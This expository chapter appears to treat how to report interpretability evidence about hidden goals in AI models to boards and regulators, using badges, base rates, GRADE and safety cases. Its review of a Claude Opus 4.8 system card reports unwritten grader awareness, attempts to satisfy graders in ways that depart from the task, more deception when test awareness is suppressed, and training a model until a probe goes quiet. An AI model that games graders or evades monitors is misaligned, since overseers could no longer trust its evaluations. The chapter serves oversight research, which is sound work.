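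A board that knows the badge's cut-off and reasons perfectly will not be misled, but it can't tell the safer models from the riskier ones. Suppose half the models with the badge have a 0.5% chance of being flawed and the other half have a 4% chance. The strictest board gains 1 point by releasing a sound model and loses 99 by releasing a flawed one, so it releases a model only if the risk is below 1%. If it sees the figures, it releases the safer models, for an average gain of half a point each, and holds the rest. If it sees only the badge, it has to treat every model as a 2.25% risk, so it releases none of them.

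### When a simple label helps

Blackwell's result assumes that reading takes no time or effort and that nobody misreads. Directors are short of time, and the apartment experiments showed that extra numbers can distract people from an obvious error. Suppose that out of 100 reports, a director misreads 20 when given full figures and 2 when given a badge, and that the badge's cut-off is wrong for the director's purposes in another 8. The badge then leads to 10 mistakes, compared with 20 for the full figures.

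Food labels provide some of the best evidence that simple labels change decisions. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues tested four kinds of front-of-pack label on more than 1,200 products in 60 French supermarkets. The most effective, a coloured letter from A to E called Nutri-Score, raised purchases of foods in the healthiest third of their category by 14%. It had no detectable effect on purchases of the other foods, so the nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought improved by only 2.5%. The labels' effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. A company that tests a badge on volunteers should therefore expect a much weaker effect on real board decisions.

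The label also suited the choice shoppers make, because they can compare the letters on the yoghurts on a shelf and will choose again next week. A board decides about one model at a time and may have nothing to compare it with.

### The cliff effect

Some readers turn continuous evidence into a pass or a fail even when nobody asks them to. Scientists often treat a result as real when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that data at least this extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. Results at 0.04 and 0.06 are almost equally strong, but confidence drops suddenly between them, which psychologists call the "cliff effect".

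In *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020) measured how much confidence in a result drops when its p-value rises from 0.04 to 0.06. They showed results from an invented drug trial to 113 researchers who use statistics in their work. Each researcher used a slider to rate their confidence that the drug increased body weight, from 0 (zero confidence) to 1 (full confidence). Confidence fell by 0.29 when the results were shown as an ordinary interval. It fell by 0.15 when colour faded beyond the ends of the interval, or when the interval had the curved outline of a violin plot. The drop for text with an exact p-value was between these two figures.

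The ordinary interval did not show 0.05, so participants must have noticed whether the bar touched zero and applied the threshold themselves. The largest drops occurred among specialists in statistics and machine learning, the group most like the people who write interpretability reports. Helske and colleagues did not test badges, but a printed "pass" would presumably make the drop steeper, because it gives the reader no other information. Participants liked the violin outline, the better display, about as much as the ordinary interval.

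### What restaurant grades achieved

Restaurant hygiene grades are probably the most studied badge. In December 1997, a month after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display a letter grade from their latest inspection. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers did not see the results.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by Jin and Leslie, combined every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 with restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions. Before the grade cards, revenue did not respond to hygiene scores. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than it would have with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%, but inspectors might have become more generous. The evidence for cleaner kitchens therefore came largely from the hospital data, in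 which Jin and Leslie reported a 20% fall in admissions for foodborne illness.

Later work was less favourable to restaurant grading. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, analysed more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. In San Diego nearly every restaurant had an A, so the grade gave customers almost no information. In New York a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later, and the letter grades introduced in 2010 brought no discernible fall in food poisoning. The system also diverted inspectors from greater health hazards to disputes about grades. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* reports somewhat better results for New York, concluding that grading improved restaurants' compliance with food safety rules but brought no clear gain in sales.

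Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, later found that the 20% figure did not hold up with better data and methods. They point to the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history. If it raised admissions before the cards were introduced, admissions would have fallen afterwards anyway. Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California, but report that the fall is pronounced only against the centre and north of the state and insignificant against the rest of the south. A regional outbreak would produce that pattern, but it might also arise if restaurants in neighbouring counties improved their hygiene in response to the Los Angeles rule.

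Customers responded to the grades, and restaurants then responded to customers, but nobody has settled whether fewer people fell ill. *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* notes that the original finding had meanwhile influenced many policy reforms. A regulator that issued badges for AI models would find it even harder to learn whether the badges worked, because a hidden goal that does serious damage should be much rarer than food poisoning and wouldn't show up in hospital records.

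### Who displays a seal, and what it certifies

All restaurants in a city that adopted the Los Angeles rule had to show their grade, but when a badge is voluntary, its meaning also depends on who applies. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites displaying a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online trustworthiness, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little checking before issuing the seal, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

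Restaurant grades can also mislead when they are voluntary. In Maricopa County, Arizona, inspectors ask the manager whether the restaurant wants a letter grade. According to *Incomplete Disclosure*, the better A restaurants tended to decline, while weaker A and stronger B restaurants used the grade to stand out. The best restaurants probably felt sure enough of their reputation to do without a grade. A customer who assumed that ungraded restaurants were hiding poor hygiene would have avoided some of the cleanest kitchens in the county. If AI developers could choose whether to seek a white-box badge, a missing badge would be similarly hard to interpret.

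Even a strict, compulsory badge can mislead readers who expect it to cover more than it does. A clean audit opinion on a company's accounts means that the auditor has reasonable assurance that they contain no material misstatement. Many investors wrongly think it also means that the business is sound or that nobody has committed fraud. Accountants call this mismatch the audit expectation gap. Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher, divided it into three parts: expectations that no auditor could meet, reasonable duties that the profession's standards leave out, and existing duties that auditors perform badly.

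The division is useful because each part needs a different remedy. Suppose the invented company's model carries a badge for its clean search. A director who takes the badge as proof that no hidden goal exists needs a better explanation of what searches can do. It is reasonable for the director to expect that analysts searched the model as thoroughly as the test models, and the regulator should require this. If the rules already require it and the analysts searched less thoroughly, the regulator needs to enforce the rules.

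### Most flags for rare events are false

A flag concerns one case at a time, and its reliability depends heavily on how common bad cases are. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of bad outputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones, and that one output in 10,000 is bad. Out of a million outputs, 100 are bad and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. The share of flags that are correct is

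$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1%. A reader who hears that the monitor is "99% accurate" and then sees a flag will probably think the output is almost certainly bad, when the odds are about a hundred to one against.

By the same arithmetic, a flag on a whole model is much more likely to be correct, because flawed models are less rare in the company's example. The company's method flags 80 of the 100 flawed models and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so 47% of flagged models have a hidden goal. Readers therefore can't judge a flag without knowing the prior probability of a flaw, often called the base rate.

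Some white-box flags produce false alarms by design. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled transcripts and measured how strongly features linked to concepts such as deception, cheating and distress were active. It flagged a transcript when a feature's highest activation reached the top 1% of a reference set. If ordinary transcripts resemble the reference set, about one in a hundred will trigger the flag for any given feature, even if nothing is wrong with them. "Flagged for deception" then means only that a feature with that label was unusually active.

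Anthropic reviewed these flags rather than treating them as verdicts. A Claude-based pipeline grouped and filtered them, and people read the most worrying transcripts. If a second check had the same error rates as the monitor in the example, but made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 98 of the 99 flagged bad outputs and only 100 of the 9,999 flagged good ones. About half of the remaining flags would then be correct.

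### Too many alerts, and too much faith in silence

People who see mostly false alarms learn to dismiss them. In hospitals, for example, prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, since many alerts do not apply to the patient. But Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that they became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit, and some of the reminders they ignored must have been worth reading.

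Raising the threshold leaves fewer flags to review, but the monitor misses more bad outputs. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false alarm rate in the earlier example from 1% to 0.1%, but also cuts sensitivity from 99% to 80%. The monitor then raises about 1,080 flags instead of 10,098, of which 7% are correct, and misses 20 bad outputs instead of one. The better setting depends on how many flags people can read carefully, so an author who reports a monitor's sensitivity should also say how many flags it raises and who reads them.

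A less obvious problem is that people trust the absence of a flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges during a simulated flight, some with a computerised aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. The aid hadn't hidden the events, but the students using it had stopped looking for them.

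Labels on some items also change how people judge the others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people true and false news headlines. Without any labels, participants said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When the researchers marked some of the false headlines as false, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the unmarked false ones. Apparently some people assumed that an unmarked headline had passed a check. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers also marked some headlines as true, because it was then clear that nobody had checked the unmarked ones.

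As with a clean search, how much reassurance a lack of flags provides depends on the monitor's sensitivity. If the monitor catches 99% of bad outputs, only one of the roughly 990,000 unflagged outputs in the example is bad. If it catches 50%, one in 20,000 is bad, compared with one in 10,000 before the monitor ran. An auditor who reads "no alerts this quarter" also has to ask whether the monitor was switched on and covered all the traffic.

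### "Very low" risk in the Opus 4.8 card

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 contains a badge in this sense. The company rated the risk of significant harm from its models' own misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", without attaching a probability to the phrase.

Anthropic's risk label had changed little in a year. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) called the risk very low but "not completely negligible", and it used nearly the same words for Opus 4.6. In July 2026, it cited a "very low" rating for Claude Fable 5 when it assessed Opus 5. Yet by the company's own account, the risk rose when Mythos Preview arrived in April. If "very low" meant anything under 1%, the risk could have grown from 0.05% to 0.9% without changing the label. Only the qualifier after "very low" shows the rise, and people tend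 to drop it when they quote the verdict. Mowshowitz, a blogger, argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that risk is rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, and that people wrongly infer from the lack of a disaster that risk must be falling.

The verdict also covers only harm from the model's own misaligned actions, not from people who misuse it. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 occasionally complied with extreme requests in tests, including simulated attempts to develop biological weapons, and says it relies on separate safeguards to stop this. The executive summary says that catastrophic risks from releasing the model "remain low". Someone briefing a board could truthfully write "low" or "very low", depending on which page they used, and the board would not know that the two phrases cover different risks.

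A critique published in June 2026 argues that some of the card's verdicts, including this one, are stated more confidently than the methods justify. It praises the card's openness and does not call the model unsafe. The card supports much of this criticism, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

Part of the critique concerns reasoning that the model doesn't write down. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated in writing about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. A tool that translates activations into text found signs of unwritten, unprompted awareness of a grader in about 5% of episodes. This fiftyfold gap doesn't measure hidden cheating, because a model can represent a grader without trying to cheat it. Anthropic's classifier judged the awareness exploitative in 0.5% of episodes, and that figure includes prompts that mentioned grading.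 The company doesn't trust the pipeline to give precise rates, and the averages describe training, not the finished model. The comparison is decent evidence that people who read only the written reasoning miss something, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how much.

The critique also raises the problem of test awareness. When Anthropic suppressed three directions linked to being tested, Opus 4.8 became moderately more deceptive and more willing to help with misuse. Suppressing unrelated directions had a similar but smaller effect, and all the suppression made the output worse, so test awareness may explain only part of the change. Anthropic judges it unlikely that this awareness significantly undermined the assessment, citing low rates of misbehaviour in pilot use and audits built from real coding sessions. Those audits were more realistic than the others, but they could still be distinguished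 from ordinary work. About 30% of them scored at or below the median real session on the test-awareness probes, compared with the 50% expected if the two groups were identical.

The critique's other main concern is that related models did much of the judging. Opus 4.7 helped review its successor's training transcripts, a variant of Opus 4.7 ran half of the automated audit, and Mythos Preview ran the other half. Models with similar training may overlook the same things. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs reduce this worry but don't remove it. Judges from the same family can still be critical. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the alignment assessment with internal discussions, and it pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model games its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of this, and published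 the review.

The card reports a set of automated tests on biological weapons, so the critique goes too far in describing Anthropic's reliance on Mythos Preview's risk assessment as a decision not to test. The company skipped expert red-teaming and trials with human participants because Opus 4.8 was less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed. That is a reasonable way to save effort, but any error in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one.

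A director who sees only "very low" learns none of this. In the body of the card, Anthropic lists six mitigating factors for two additional routes to harm, through use by other AI developers and by governments. It gives a reason for each factor and grades four as moderate and two as weak, so a reader can disagree with a particular grade. But the final verdict is an overall judgement, and Anthropic gives no rule for combining the grades, so outsiders can't work out how much weaker a factor would have to be to change the label.

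### How a cut-off changes what developers do

Blackwell's argument takes the original report as given, but a developer that knows the cut-off can change the report. A company at 5.2% has every reason to get below 5%, and a company at 2.4% has no reason to reach 1%. The first company might improve its model. It might also prefer the assumptions that give 2.4%, or rerun the analysis. If each defensible way of doing the analysis has a 30% chance of giving a result under 5%, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

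$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

The analysts need not be dishonest. They only have to stop looking for problems once the result is good enough.

A badge awarded when a white-box probe does not respond also gives developers a reason to train the model until the probe stops responding. This training may remove the bad behaviour, or it may remove only the trace that the probe detects, and the model earns the badge either way. Anthropic says that it sometimes fixed training problems that its feature monitoring had revealed, but never used the feature activations directly as a training signal. That restraint helps to keep the monitor informative.

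Whoever sets the cut-off can also exploit readers who make no mistakes. Suppose 70 of 100 models carry a 2% risk and 30 carry a 20% risk, and a board accepts risks up to 10%. If the board sees each model's risk, it will release the 70 and stop the 30. If developers instead persuade the regulator to adopt a badge so lenient that all 100 models pass, the average risk among models with the badge is 7.4%, and a board that knows nothing else about the models will rationally release them all. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. San Diego's restaurant grades are roughly like such a badge because nearly every restaurant gets an A, though nobody may have planned it that way.

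### How to make a badge less misleading

The simplest change is to add levels. If the regulator split its pass into "under 1%" and "1 to 5%", the strictest of the three boards would know that the company's model exceeds its limit. By Blackwell's result, splitting a level can never hurt a reader who uses information perfectly. But each split adds a threshold that developers can aim for and at which readers can mistake a small difference for a large one. Printing the estimate beside the grade reduces both problems, since readers can then see how close 4.9% and 5.1% are.

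A stated reason lets readers see whether the badge applies to their decision, which extra levels can't do. If the badge reads "Pass: the search found no hidden goal of the kinds planted in the test models", a director who is worried about some other kind can see that the result doesn't cover it. Ho recommends going further and publishing the detailed data behind restaurant grades, so that researchers and journalists can check how well the inspections work. Few directors would open such a file, but they would benefit if someone else did. However, the experiments on explanations showed that reasons can also persuade people who can't check them.

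An "undetermined" grade would help most with white-box evidence, because so much of it is inconclusive. A regulator could award a pass only when the whole range of plausible estimates lies below 5%, a fail only when it all lies above, and "undetermined" otherwise. The company's range runs from 0.7% to 5.2%, so its model would be undetermined, and the company would have a good reason to test the method on more than 20 flawed models. The grade would also stop readers from mistaking a model that nobody had properly checked for one that had passed, which is the problem with unmarked headlines. But it works only if it has consequences. If a model can go on sale with that grade, a developer that expects to fail is better off producing weak evidence than strong evidence.

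An expiry date deals with badges that were accurate when issued but may have since gone out of date. For AI models, an event is often a better trigger for expiry than a date. Anthropic tested evaluation awareness on an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.8 and expected the results to hold for the final version. They may well have held, but a badge based on them should lapse if further training changes the model substantially or a serious incident contradicts one of the badge's assumptions. When Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August 2026, anyone still relying on a slide from May had no sign that the verdict was out of date.

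## What should a report contain?

A badge gives a director too little information, and few directors could understand the analysts' full records. Researchers have proposed several formats between these extremes. Most specify what analysts should disclose to other specialists, and none of those designed for interpretability comes with a trial showing that it helps boards or regulators judge models better. Medical researchers have run such trials on summaries in their own field, and safety engineers have decades of experience writing for people who must decide whether to approve a dangerous system.

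### What analysts should write down

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a workflow for claims about a model's internals. Suppose the invented company's analysts also report a circuit that they think makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Following the workflow, they might write:

- Target: the circuit should reproduce the model's decision to refuse or comply on 2,000 dangerous requests in English. The analysts considered only circuits, not other kinds of explanation.
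- Residual error: the best circuit disagrees with the model on 12% of the requests.
- Uncertainty: on a fresh sample of requests, the figure would probably be between 10% and 14%.
- Other explanations: a different circuit of the same size fits equally well, so the analysts report both.
- Comparison with random networks: the same search on 20 copies with random parameters never found a circuit that matched its network so closely.
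- Scope: the claim is causal and covers these requests, not other languages or long conversations.

The workflow requires less computation than its number of steps suggests. Twenty random copies can be enough to reach the usual 5% significance threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 4.8%. Analysts can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty, and some of the comparisons need only a single run of the model.

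The paper lets analysts choose the target, so they could pick one that favours their preferred explanation as long as they disclose their choice. It also excludes studies of what people understand. A director could therefore misread a chapter that follows the workflow exactly.

Barez and colleagues include the reader in their proposal, which evaluates claims on five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness is how well a method's importance scores match what happens when analysts change the components. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for, and stability is whether the finding holds under new random seeds, settings and wordings. Causal validity covers how far the behaviour depends on the circuit, how far the circuit alone can produce it, and whether the circuit affects anything else.

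Suppose the model refuses 90 of 100 dangerous requests. It refuses 18 when analysts disable the circuit, and 63 when they disable everything except the circuit. Then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{18}{90} = 0.8, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{63}{90} = 0.7.$$

If disabling the circuit lowers refusals by 72 points and the model's arithmetic score by 8, the circuit's specificity is 72/(72 + 8), or 0.9. Someone who hears only that the circuit "causes refusals" would not know that a fifth of refusals continue without it.

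The fifth dimension, human interpretability, includes how much better people predict the model's behaviour with the explanation than without it. If directors predict 60% of its decisions correctly without the explanation and 62% with it, they have learned little, even if they found it clear. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report results on all five dimensions, including failures. They concede that studies with people are slow and expensive, and that any pass mark may be arbitrary. A director who reads "necessity 0.8" still needs someone to explain whether 0.8 is enough for the decision.

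### A pass mark for regulatory filings

*Explanation Multiplicity* does set a pass mark, based on how many defensible analyses lead to the same claim. Its protocol has five steps:

1. The developer lists the choices of method that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option.
2. It publishes the code that turns a circuit into a written claim. The code must give the same claim every time, so it cannot use a language model.
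3. It runs the analyses and computes the share that led to the most common claim, $\pi^*$, and the chance that two analyses disagree.
4. It may file the claim if $\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the disagreement that the regulator tolerates.
5. It reports both numbers, the share of analyses that each option caused it to discard, and separate results for groups such as circuits of the same size.

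If the regulator tolerates 20% disagreement, at least 80% of the analyses must support the claim. In Mahale's experiment only 41.1% did, so the developer could not have filed the claim. The rule is practical for an office without interpretability specialists because the regulator would not have to decide which method is correct.

The fifth step reveals problems that may not show in the headline figure. For example, one of Mahale's metrics rejected 0.3% of its analyses and another rejected 77.9%.

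A developer could still manipulate the result by choosing which analysis options to list as defensible. Every analysis that ended in a circuit of 10,000 connections led to the same claim, so a developer that listed only circuits of that size would pass with perfect agreement. Random circuits of that size also led to a single claim, so the agreement would not be evidence about the model. Vague claims also pass more easily. When the claim had only two possible versions, the more common one reached 72.9% agreement. A regulator would have to review the list and require a claim specific enough to be useful.

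### Audits and checklists

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* uses an invented example to show how much an auditor can find with access to the model. A medical model reads short descriptions of patients and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. Researchers claim to have found the components responsible. They changed the key symptoms in a description, restored one component's original activations, and checked whether the model moved back towards "urgent". The auditors obtain the exact model and data, read the altered descriptions and reproduce the main results on new examples. They find no problems until they examine how the researchers measured success.

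The researchers had looked only at the probability of "urgent". Suppose that restoring a component changes the output like this:

| Model's answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 10% | 20% |
| Not urgent | 20% | 40% |
| Anything else | 70% | 40% |

The probability of "urgent" doubles, but "not urgent" remains twice as likely. The auditors therefore compare the model's raw scores for the two answers. The difference between those scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities:

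$$\ln\frac{0.10}{0.20} = \ln\frac{0.20}{0.40} \approx -0.69.$$

The measure has not changed, so the component does nothing to favour "urgent" over "not urgent". In the paper's example, several components that had seemed important have negligible or negative effects on this measure, and the auditors reject the claim until the researchers repeat the study. An auditor with only a written summary could have questioned the measure but not recalculated the result.

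The paper also has a ten-item checklist for claims that a small circuit performs a task. The written explanation in its example passes eight items, including causal tests and comparisons with random baselines. It fails the other two because nobody repeated the analysis with several random seeds or checked what happens when two connections are equally good candidates for removal.

Mahale's results suggest that the choice of evaluation metric affects the claims far more than the random seed does, but no item on the checklist covers it. The checklist paper's separate guide to activation patching does recommend trying other metrics, so a thorough auditor might catch the problem. But an explanation could pass all ten items and still depend on a metric that another analyst would not have chosen. The paper warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and it treats its guidelines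 as one input to a wider discussion.

Letter grades carry the same risk. The paper sketches software that would combine several pieces of evidence into a grade from A to E, but the grade in its example reflects only how few unnecessary connections a circuit contains. In the earlier loan example, where components $A$ and $B$ can each approve a loan, a circuit containing only $A$ has nothing unnecessary in it, so it could earn the top grade even though disabling $A$ would not stop approvals. A reader would probably take the grade as a rating of the whole claim.

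A more promising idea is to link each claim to the plots, experiments and assumptions it depends on. If one of these turns out to be wrong, everyone who follows the claim gets an alert. Such a system could have alerted readers when Anthropic corrected its risk document for Mythos Preview.

### Explanations written by machines

Language models now write many of the labels and descriptions that analysts rely on. Barez and colleagues propose that human experts review a random sample of these, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged. The labeling software would write each description several times under different settings, and a person would review any inconsistent answers. Auditors would also try to fool the software with planted features, and measure its error rate on features that people already understand.

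A sample with no errors, like a search that finds no problems, doesn't prove that none exist. If experts check 5% of 1,000 machine-written feature labels and find no errors in those 50, as many as 6% of all the labels could still be wrong. A random sample can also easily miss a rare but serious case, so reviewers should also read the most worrying cases, as the human auditor did in Anthropic's January trial.

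Barez and colleagues want regulators to treat machine-written explanations as hypotheses until a person or a causal test has validated them, and to review old findings when the developer trains the model further. By that standard, when a report quotes a sentence from a tool that translates activations into text, such as "the model suspects a test", it should give the supporting evidence beside it.

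### Standards for other AI tests

The most developed reporting standards for AI cover what models can do, not their internals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its three lead authors each independently extended an earlier checklist, drawing on shortcomings they had seen in developers' reports, then revised the result after expert review. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the standard to three developers' reports from spring 2025, partly to find out which recommendations are hard to follow.

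An outsider can do this scoring from the published report without the developer's cooperation, and a standard for white-box evidence could work the same way. But the points measure disclosure, so a developer that fully documents a weak test could outscore one that says little about a strong test, and a dangerous model could have an excellent report. A total score would also become a badge, with the same problems.

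Other standards are appearing quickly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes its own format for reporting evaluations, and cites a January 2026 draft from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a protocol called PREP-Eval. PREP-Eval combines reporting with pre-registration, in which researchers record their plans before they see any results. Pre-registration would help with interpretability evidence because analysts who fix their settings in advance cannot keep changing them until the estimate falls below a regulator's cut-off.

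### How medicine rates and summarises evidence

Doctors who write treatment guidelines also have to summarise technical evidence for people who will not read the studies. Many use GRADE, a system that rates how certain a body of evidence is as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons, and can raise it in some cases, such as when an effect is very large. Nobody has validated GRADE for interpretability, but the five reasons carry over well:

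| Reason to lower the rating | Equivalent for an interpretability result |
|---|---|
| Flaws in how researchers ran the studies | Analysts knew which test models had the flaw |
| Studies disagree | Defensible methods lead to different claims |
| Evidence is indirect | The test flaws were planted, but the worry is about natural ones |
| Estimates are imprecise | The trial used only 20 flawed models |
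| Researchers did not publish some results | The write-up omits analyses that failed |

The invented company's trial used models whose flaws were known, so reviewers might start its certainty rating at high. They would lower it one level because 20 models are too few for a precise estimate, and another because the flaws were planted, leaving it at low. A reviewer who thinks planted flaws are a very poor guide to naturally occurring ones could lower it two levels for that reason, to very low. The rating still depends on judgement, but readers can see which judgement matters and disagree with it. Anthropic's overall risk verdicts don't let readers do this. The author should write "low certainty" in full and give the reason beside it, because a hurried director may otherwise think "low" means low risk.

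Reviewers often present GRADE ratings in a summary-of-findings table. Each row covers one outcome that matters to patients and gives the number of people affected with and without the treatment, the amount of evidence and its certainty. Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman (2010) tested these tables in a small randomised trial with 33 people at a meeting of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. Each person received a review with or without a table. On one question about the results, 93% of those with the table answered correctly, compared with 44% of those without it. On another question, the figures were 87% and 11%. People with the table took about 90 seconds on average to find the key information, compared with four minutes for those without it.

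Those differences are large, even for such a small trial. But the participants already worked with medical reviews, and the trial measured whether they could find and understand results, not what they decided. The trial supports putting the main numbers in a short table at the front, but it is weaker evidence that a director new to the subject would use them well.

### Safety cases

The formats so far describe evidence, but a board also needs to know why the evidence is enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases, which are used in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It sets out the claim, the argument, the supporting evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. The developer usually writes it, someone independent reviews it, and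 a board or regulator then decides. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so a search that found no problem counts as evidence of safety only if the developer can explain why it would have found a problem if there were one.

The claim can be very specific. In one illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities to cause such an event, and the evidence includes capability tests and reports from outside red-teamers. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement in how people use the model, after which the developer has to write a new case.

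For the invented company, the claim might be that the chance of a hidden goal is below 5%. The argument would have two premises: a hidden goal was unlikely to begin with, and the search would probably have found one if it existed. The trial on test models supports only the second premise, so the first needs its own evidence, such as a review of the training data. Writing the argument out makes it obvious if nobody has done that review.

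A good safety case also records the doubts that could defeat it, which engineers call defeaters. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, sort defeaters by which part of the argument they would undermine. If the model were caught pursuing an undisclosed goal, that would contradict the company's claim. If the analysts had known which test models were flawed, that would discredit the evidence. If natural hidden goals look different from planted ones, the conclusion would not follow even if the evidence were sound. The company should record what it did about each doubt and mark the ones that remain open, such as the doubt about natural goals.

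There is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics object that safety cases can create false reassurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review.

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, suggest judging how well people explain a safety claim by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. Speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, state only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. In one invented exchange, a regulator asks about bias in a system that predicts when patients can come off a ventilator. The developer replies that age, gender and ethnicity are among the inputs but seem to have almost no effect, and later admits to not having trained a version without those inputs.

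In another exchange, a patient asks how the clinician can be sure that the system will be right. The clinician answers that the system only assists, that its predictions agree with clinical judgement, and that its prediction for this patient will be correct. Kaas and Habli consider this answer sufficient for someone without medical training, but it gives no error rate, and a lay listener cannot check an expert's confidence. Kaas and Habli also say the conversation is meant to persuade the listener of a claim, which they assume is true. A board has to decide whether the claim is true, so "enough information" should mean enough to reject the claim if it is false.

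The table compares who would check each format, one problem it would probably have caught, and one it could miss.

| Format | Who checks | Would probably have caught | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Not specified | A sentiment probe that does no better on BERT than on random copies | A director's misreading of an accurate chapter |
| Five dimensions, Barez and colleagues | Researchers, partly by testing readers | An explanation that seems clear but does not help people predict the model | A flaw in behaviour that nobody tested |
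| Filing protocol, Mahale | Regulator, from the developer's figures | Contradictory claims about early and late layers | A mistake that most methods share |
| Circuit checklist, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* | Software or a reviewer reading the text | A missing comparison with random baselines | A result that depends on the metric |
| Safeguards for machine-written text, Barez and colleagues | Auditors and regulators | The chronicle that a tool invented for a text on Korean history | Rare errors outside the sample |
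| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Any outside reader | A test described too vaguely to interpret | A weak test with full documentation |
| GRADE | A panel of reviewers | A firm conclusion from 20 test models | A doubt that nobody thought of |
| Safety case, Buhl and colleagues | Independent reviewer, then board or regulator | A clean search with no argument that it was adequate | An error that both writer and reviewer overlook |

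### A one-page report for the invented company

A one-page report can borrow from several formats, since no single one suits a board. In the table below, the first two rows are for a director who will read nothing else, and the other rows give the reasons. The right-hand column shows a misleading version in which every statement is true. An appendix for auditors would list the features, the settings the analysts tried and the result for each test model.

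| | One-page report | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release the model on 1 March or hold it for more tests. | For information. |
| Finding | A search of part of the model found no sign of a hidden goal. If the chance of one was 10% beforehand, it is now about 2.4%. This estimate has low certainty, because the trial was small and used planted flaws. | Internal audit: no hidden goals found. |
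| What analysts examined | 1,000 of about a million features, chosen by their labels, in the version of 3 February. | Analysts used advanced white-box tools to examine features linked to deception. |
| Measured error rates | On test models searched the same way, the method caught 16 of 20 hidden goals and raised 2 false alarms on 20 sound models. | The method was 85% accurate on test models. |
| Main doubts | Because the trial was small, 2.4% could be anything from 0.7% to 5.2%. If the method catches natural goals half as often as planted ones, the chance is 6.9%. Nobody has measured this. | As with any test, some uncertainty remains. |
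| What would change the conclusion | A flag from a second method, poor results on natural flaws, or any further training of the model. A director who thought the chance was 50% beforehand should now put it at 18%. | The company will continue to monitor the model. |
| Who checked | An outside auditor repeated the search on 10 of the 40 test models and got the same results. Nobody outside the company has searched this model. | Independent experts reviewed the work. |

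Stating the decision lets directors compare the evidence with the risk they will accept, whereas labelling the report "For information" suggests that nobody needs to decide anything. Suppose the directors' starting estimate of the risk is 10%. Those who accept a risk of up to 10% can release the model under every assumption on the page. Those with a limit of 5% have to form a view about natural flaws, and can ask for more tests if they don't have one.

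The line from the company's slide is misleading. The words "advanced" and "deception" in the description of the tools make it worse, because they suggest a thorough search without giving its size. The full report also identifies the version that analysts searched, so a director can ask whether the company has trained the model since.

The 85% figure is correct, since the method was right about 34 of the 40 test models. But it counts missed goals and false alarms together, and it depends on the fact that half the test models had a hidden goal. If only one model in ten had a hidden goal, the method would be right 89% of the time. A method that never flagged anything would be useless, yet it would be right 90% of the time.

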